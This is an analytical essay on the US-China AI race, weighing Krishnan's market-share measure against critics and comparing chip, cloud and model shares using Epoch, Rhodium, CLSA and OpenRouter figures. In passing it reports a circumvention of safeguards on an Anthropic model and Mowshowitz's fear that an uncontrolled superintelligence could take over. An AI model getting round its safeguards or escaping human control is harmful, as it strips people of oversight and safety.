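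These are DeepSeek's own figures, and caching improved them a lot. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, but the system could reuse earlier results for 97.2 percent of them, according to Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). That leaves fewer than 3,000 new tokens per request on average. The announcement concerned inference, so it isn't evidence that Huawei's chips can train a leading model. The code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which suggests that DeepSeek wants a choice of suppliers.

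Graylin argues that denying American chips to China speeds up domestic alternatives, and DeepSeek's progress fits his argument. But the controls may not have caused that progress, because he also says that Beijing has pushed leading labs to optimize their models for local chips before release, which it could have done without American controls. The safest conclusion is that a determined customer can escape the lock-in Krishnan was counting on, at least for inference and with a lot of engineering.

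Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at China's CCID Research Institute, told Science and Technology Daily that moving inference to domestic chips could free high-end ones for developing the next frontier models. His point undermines the distinction Kratsios drew between small-scale inference and large training runs, because any chip used for inference can free a better one for training. An older American chip would do this as well as an Ascend.

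### Whether market share is the right finish line

Mowshowitz also rejects market share as the measure. He thinks the race that matters is to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that market share before then mostly helps fund development. He sees little lock-in because customers can usually switch models when a better one comes out, and he expects AI to make switching chips easier too.

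He doesn't think building superintelligence first would be safe. If a developer builds it before anyone knows how to make it do what people want, he expects humanity to lose control of the future, and possibly to die out, whichever country the developer comes from. His advice about chips is for people who intend to race regardless. Some readers who shared his fears objected that if the race is so dangerous, everyone may benefit from an American government that runs it badly.

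Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), have since argued in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published by Lawfare, that there is no race worth running because competition over AI has no finish line. A leader's progress can also help its competitors. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, but the release showed other developers that step-by-step reasoning worked, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival's outputs, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

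Their economic argument is the most damaging to Krishnan. They find few of the network effects that make a social media platform more valuable as more people join it, so a company that leads today may not keep its customers. Graylin offers some support, writing that the most popular model in the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025.

But Arbel and Tokson allow for exceptions, such as the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Leads in that industry have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, huge investments and know-how that nobody can download. Chips have more in common with lithography machines than with chatbots, so the argument works better against counting American models than against counting American chips, although DeepSeek's work with Huawei shows that chip customers can switch suppliers too.

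Krishnan is also less committed to a finish line than the word "race" suggests, since a company has to defend its market share every year. Arbel and Tokson mainly oppose using the race to argue that every regulation helps China. They fear that this argument will lead companies to skimp on safety testing and militaries to delegate too much to AI. Krishnan has used the race in this way. After Trump signed an order directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws, Krishnan said it would ensure that the United States would "dominate and lead in this AI race," according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

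The main defense of his measure is that AI will spread like earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers. Countries gained from those by using them throughout the economy, whether or not they had invented them. Sacks made this case in May 2025 by quoting an article by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu, who wrote that "those who adopt and diffuse a technology the fastest win." Graylin, who has spent decades building technology businesses in China, agrees that adoption is what counts. He notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and estimates that the lag of China's best models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its controls.

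But adoption and market share are different. An Indian hospital that uses an American model to treat more patients has adopted AI successfully, and most of the benefit stays in India. An American factory can gain just as much from a free Chinese model without adding to America's market share. Graylin uses the adoption argument to recommend much narrower export controls and more cooperation with China on safety. Krishnan needs the further claim that suppliers gain lasting income or influence from other people's adoption, which again depends on lock-in.

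The two sides differ most over whether a lead in AI will soon start to compound. If AI systems become able to do most of the work of improving AI, a country a few months ahead could extend its lead, and the computing power it had at that point would matter far more than its customers. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen. They expect diminishing returns, with electricity and industrial capacity as the eventual limits, and China is strong in both. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but he accepts that if it is a long way off, AI is a more ordinary technology and Americans should want market share in it.

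Answering that question wouldn't fully settle whether to sell chips to China. Mowshowitz argues that even in the slower scenario, getting to better products first depends on keeping an advantage in computing power. So someone who shares Krishnan's whole picture of the future could still agree with Amodei about those sales.

### Whose interests the argument serves

The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence over government, published its profile of Krishnan in a series about "AI villains." The profile argues a case against him, but much of it is factual and can be checked. Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz in November 2024. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, were major backers of Trump's campaign that year. Each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump political action committee and $12.5 million to one that supports the cryptocurrency industry. The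 group also reports that the firm spent $100,000 in 2024 on lobbying Congress about technology, cryptocurrency and energy.

Most of this criticism concerns his former employer. The profile doesn't accuse Krishnan of profiting from any particular decision. By its account, his investment work was in social media and then at the firm's London office, which backed blockchain and cryptocurrency companies. It quotes his reason for allowing chip exports to China: "we want to make sure that our ecosystem has market share."

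The word "our" in that sentence suggests a better version of the complaint. If the national goal is market share, whatever helps American technology companies sell more counts as success for the country, almost by definition. That may seem natural to someone who has spent a career in those companies, but an official whose first concern was military risk or workers' wages would probably have chosen another measure, and might have asked sooner what the country gives up by selling.

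None of this shows that the argument is wrong. Policies that enrich an industry sometimes benefit the country too, and the other participants have interests of their own. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and stands to gain if they are short of chips. Mowshowitz disclosed that he owned Nvidia shares while arguing against what Nvidia wanted, which may make him more credible but doesn't make him right. In May 2025, Krishnan rejected Huang's plea for easier sales to China, which a mere spokesman for the industry would have had no reason to do.

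Motive is more useful for deciding which claims need checking. The public can't easily verify officials' promises that inspections in the Gulf will prevent diversion, so close ties to the sellers are a good reason to ask for evidence. The claim about Huawei's revenue requires much less trust because anyone can compare it with Huawei's supply problems and Beijing's instructions to Chinese buyers. The weaknesses this comparison shows have nothing to do with where Krishnan used to work.

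## Who is ahead if market share is the measure?

At the end of 2026, the United States is far ahead in AI chips and cloud services. In models, it trails on a widely cited count of tokens but leads on spending.

Krishnan suggested tracking market share by counting tokens at inference. Axios called the idea "aspirational," partly because Chinese use is hard to measure. A company that sells access to a closed model can count its own tokens, but it doesn't have to publish the total. With an open-weight model, even the developer can't count every token, because copies run on private servers. The public figures therefore cover one layer or one marketplace at a time.

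### Choosing what to count

Suppose, as an invented example, that the whole world used 100 tokens:

- 40 from American models on American chips;
- 50 from Chinese models on American chips;
- 10 from Chinese models on Chinese chips.

The American share of tokens is 90 percent by chip and 40 percent by model. It is also 40 percent by full stack, which counts only tokens produced by an American model on an American chip. If an American token costs ten times as much as a Chinese one, American models account for about 87 percent of model revenue (400 of every 460 dollars). If customers in China used only the ten tokens on Chinese chips, excluding China's home market would raise the American share to 100 percent by chip and 44 percent by model.

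Krishnan never settled whether China's home market counts. Including it makes the American position look worse at every layer, and makes the result depend partly on what the Chinese government lets its companies buy.

Applications are harder to classify. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its internal AI spending, partly by sending its engineers' requests to Chinese open-weight models by default, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group. The software those engineers write is an American application, but a Chinese model helped produce it.

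Tokens are also an odd unit. A token in a medical diagnosis counts the same as one in a joke, and a model that reasons at length scores higher than one that reaches the same answer in fewer tokens. Counting users instead ignores how much each person uses AI, so someone who opens a chatbot once a month counts as much as a programmer who runs AI agents all day.

### Chips and cloud services

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Only Huawei is Chinese. Somala and Bye estimate that it will supply about 4 percent of the total computing power that it and Nvidia produce. Including the other three American designers would make its share smaller.

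Epoch counts chips that are ready to install, so some of them aren't running yet. It also leaves out smaller Chinese designers, which matter more inside China. Suppliers other than Nvidia and Huawei had 38 percent of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures reported by TechNode. Even so, only a very large omission would change who leads worldwide.

American companies design these chips, but much of the manufacturing happens elsewhere. Nvidia depends on TSMC in Taiwan to make its processors, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold roughly 85 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory. Rhodium Group's "dominant" rating for chips applies to a bloc it calls the G7+, which includes Taiwan, South Korea and the whole European Union.

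The chips are also concentrated in the United States. Rhodium cites an Epoch estimate that the country had 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China had 15 percent, which left about 10 percent for everywhere else, including the countries that Krishnan wanted to win over. These figures don't measure each country's share of AI use, because foreign customers can use American data centers over the internet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that the largest cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

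Synergy Research Group publishes the standard market share figures for cloud services. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 67 percent of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Amazon's share fell by two percentage points over the year while Google's rose by two. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* ranks Alibaba, the nearest Chinese competitor, fourth in the third quarter of 2025, when third-placed Google was nearly four times its size.

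The 67 percent leaves out Oracle and the smaller American companies that rent out AI chips, so the full American share is higher. But Synergy's figures cover all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary storage and web hosting, so the split for AI alone may be different.

### Models

Most claims about which countries' models process the world's tokens rely on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. Chinese models processed about 61 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in May 2026, according to *China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026), an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing VC. The figure was about 56 percent when Wing VC counted only the vendors it could identify.

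Demand for Chinese models also came from outside China. American companies on OpenRouter got about 58 percent of their tokens from Chinese models in July, triple the share in mid-January, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*.

Zhitong Finance's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026) reported the brokerage CLSA's comparison of OpenRouter's token counts with spending. The request counts in the table come from Liu's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026) and cover four model companies from each country.

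| Measure on OpenRouter | Period | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | January 2026 | 65% | 22% |
| Tokens | September 2026 | 31% | 65% |
| Spending | January 2026 | 94% | 6% |
| Spending | September 2026 | 70% | 30% |
| Requests | November 30 to December 6, 2026 | 46.9% | 43.9% |

In September, Chinese models led two to one in tokens, while American models led by slightly more than that in spending. American models therefore brought in about five times as much per token, which fits CLSA's estimate that Chinese models cost about 80 percent less. American models also led narrowly in requests, which suggests that Chinese models' lead in tokens comes largely from longer tasks. OpenRouter counts the tokens in prompts as well as answers, so an agent that rereads a long file at every step adds to the total each time.

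The American share of spending on the marketplace fell by 24 percentage points in eight months, but the amount spent on American models rose because the marketplace was growing very fast. CLSA found that weekly spending on Chinese models had grown about 27-fold during the year. Combined with the change in shares, this implies that spending on American models roughly quadrupled. Losing share is a failure by Krishnan's measure, but this was not obviously a bad year for American developers' business.

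In late November, Liu (2026) reported a more dramatic gap in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, with Chinese models handling nine times as many tokens as American ones. That ratio covers only the ten most-used models. Seven were Chinese, with 65.8 percent of the platform's tokens, and three were American, with 7.3 percent. Models outside the top ten handled the remaining 27 percent.

A single DeepSeek model accounted for almost 40 percent of all tokens that week, so the totals depend heavily on its popularity. Based on the totals in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the leading Chinese models had about 53 percent of tokens in the week to November 22. Their share was 66 percent the next week and 58 percent the week after. In the seven days to December 7, use of Tencent's Hy4 flash fell 65 percent from the previous week, while use of Claude Opus 5.5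 rose 46 percent, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Customers who switch this easily are poor evidence for the lock-in that Krishnan expected, whichever country is ahead.

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) cautions that its rankings describe "traffic routed through OpenRouter, not the whole market," and don't include usage on a developer's own API. They also leave out the use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their own apps, and of models that companies run privately. Developers who choose a marketplace built for comparing models are probably more sensitive to price than most customers. Their work is also unusual, since programming made up more than half of OpenRouter's usage by mid-2026, according to Wing VC.

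OpenRouter's marketplace is also small. CLSA put annualized spending on its models at a little over $1.5 billion in September. Nvidia's data center business takes in that much about every day and a half at its October-quarter pace. The Chinese assistant Doubao alone was handling 120 trillion tokens a day by mid-2026, according to Wing VC. At that rate, it would take two days to handle as many tokens as OpenRouter did in the first week of December.

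These omissions bias the count in different directions. Including the American labs' direct business would probably raise the American share, especially of spending. Including Doubao and other Chinese apps would greatly raise the Chinese share of tokens, but much of that use is inside China, so the size of the increase depends on whether the home market counts.

Broader figures don't show clearly who is ahead. On Hugging Face, where developers download open-weight models, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads in 2025 and American models for 31 percent, according to Rhodium Group. But downloads don't measure how much a model is used, and these figures leave out the closed models that bring American labs most of their income.

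Wing VC gives a second example of the gap between token use and revenue. By May 2026, DeepSeek had about 17 percent of the tokens on Vercel, an American web-hosting company, but only about 1 percent of the revenue. Wing VC also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic still collect most of the industry's revenue, because they charge more and sell directly to businesses. That is plausible and fits the OpenRouter spending data, but it is an investor's judgment rather than a measurement.

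### Chinese models on American chips

Real users also get tokens from Chinese models running on American chips, like the 50 in the invented example. Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Sam Bresnick argue in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Fortune, 2026) that this reveals a contradiction in the administration's strategy. Chinese chips are too scarce to run Chinese models for users around the world, but American-owned data centers rent capacity to companies that offer those models globally. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model.

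The success of American chips and cloud services therefore helps Chinese models compete with American ones. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick say this brings China influence abroad and its developers revenue. For example, Moonshot AI requires companies to negotiate terms with it if they serve its Kimi K3 model and have more than $20 million in annual sales. The three support the November rule on remote access but don't think it resolves the contradiction, because an American company can still run a Chinese model itself.

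The best reply is that American companies still get paid for chips and computing time. When Amazon hosts an open-weight model, the customer pays Amazon, and the model's developer may get a fee or nothing. So some of the 30 percent of OpenRouter spending that CLSA attributes to Chinese models probably stays with American hosts. Cheap models can also increase demand for hardware by making new uses affordable. Wing VC argues that profits go to the companies that supply computing power or reach customers, while competition reduces the profits of model developers.

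Control matters as well as income. Capri (2026) argues in *The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure* that the United States will stay dominant as long as it controls the chips, data centers and undersea cables that AI depends on. American law can require American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad, including records of how customers use AI. This gives Washington leverage even when customers run a Chinese model on an American cloud, but it also gives foreign governments a reason to avoid American clouds.

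How much the United States loses when American companies host Chinese models depends on what the customers would otherwise do. If they would have bought an American model, its developer loses a sale. If they would have used less AI, or run the same Chinese model on non-American hardware, hosting it brings in money that American companies wouldn't have earned. The CLSA figures suggest some of each, since American models lost share while spending on them grew. If American companies refused to host Chinese models, other providers could still download them and run them on chips they already own.

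Rhodium Group's study offers a way to test both arguments by dividing the AI stack into eight layers and scoring market shares at each from zero to four. It rates the G7+ as dominant in chips and cloud services but finds the two sides at parity in models, which is roughly the pattern that worries Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick. But Rhodium mostly supports the reply. It finds that switching models is far easier than replacing hardware and that many companies already use several models at once, which would make a large share of the model layer less valuable. It also finds that Chinese developers earn little directly from permissively licensed models.

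But Rhodium expects Beijing to go beyond supplying free models and try to turn their popularity into sales of Chinese applications, devices and eventually data centers with Chinese chips. The 50 tokens on American chips would then run on Chinese ones. Huawei's supply problems make this unlikely on a large scale soon, and Rhodium expects Chinese cloud companies to have limited capacity to compete abroad through 2030. Huawei's flagship system also needs 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia one to deliver the same computing power, which is a serious drawback in countries short of electricity.

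American policy can also push customers toward Chinese models. According to Rhodium, someone found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and an export control order then forced the company to cut off all users days after launch. Nobody can revoke access to a model that a customer has already downloaded, which may matter more than price to a foreign hospital or ministry.

Rhodium's broader objection is that the usual focus on chips, cloud services and advanced models "disproportionately flatters areas of US strength." Its own list of layers includes raw materials, energy, communications networks and connected devices, and it puts China ahead in all of these except networks, where the G7+ has a slight edge. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials, and in 2023 it accounted for 47 percent of the world's smartphone exports. Since 2018, Huawei and ZTE have made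 about half of all sales of 5G radio equipment outside China and the G7. Krishnan used 5G as a warning, but his list of layers leaves out the networks that people will use to reach AI.
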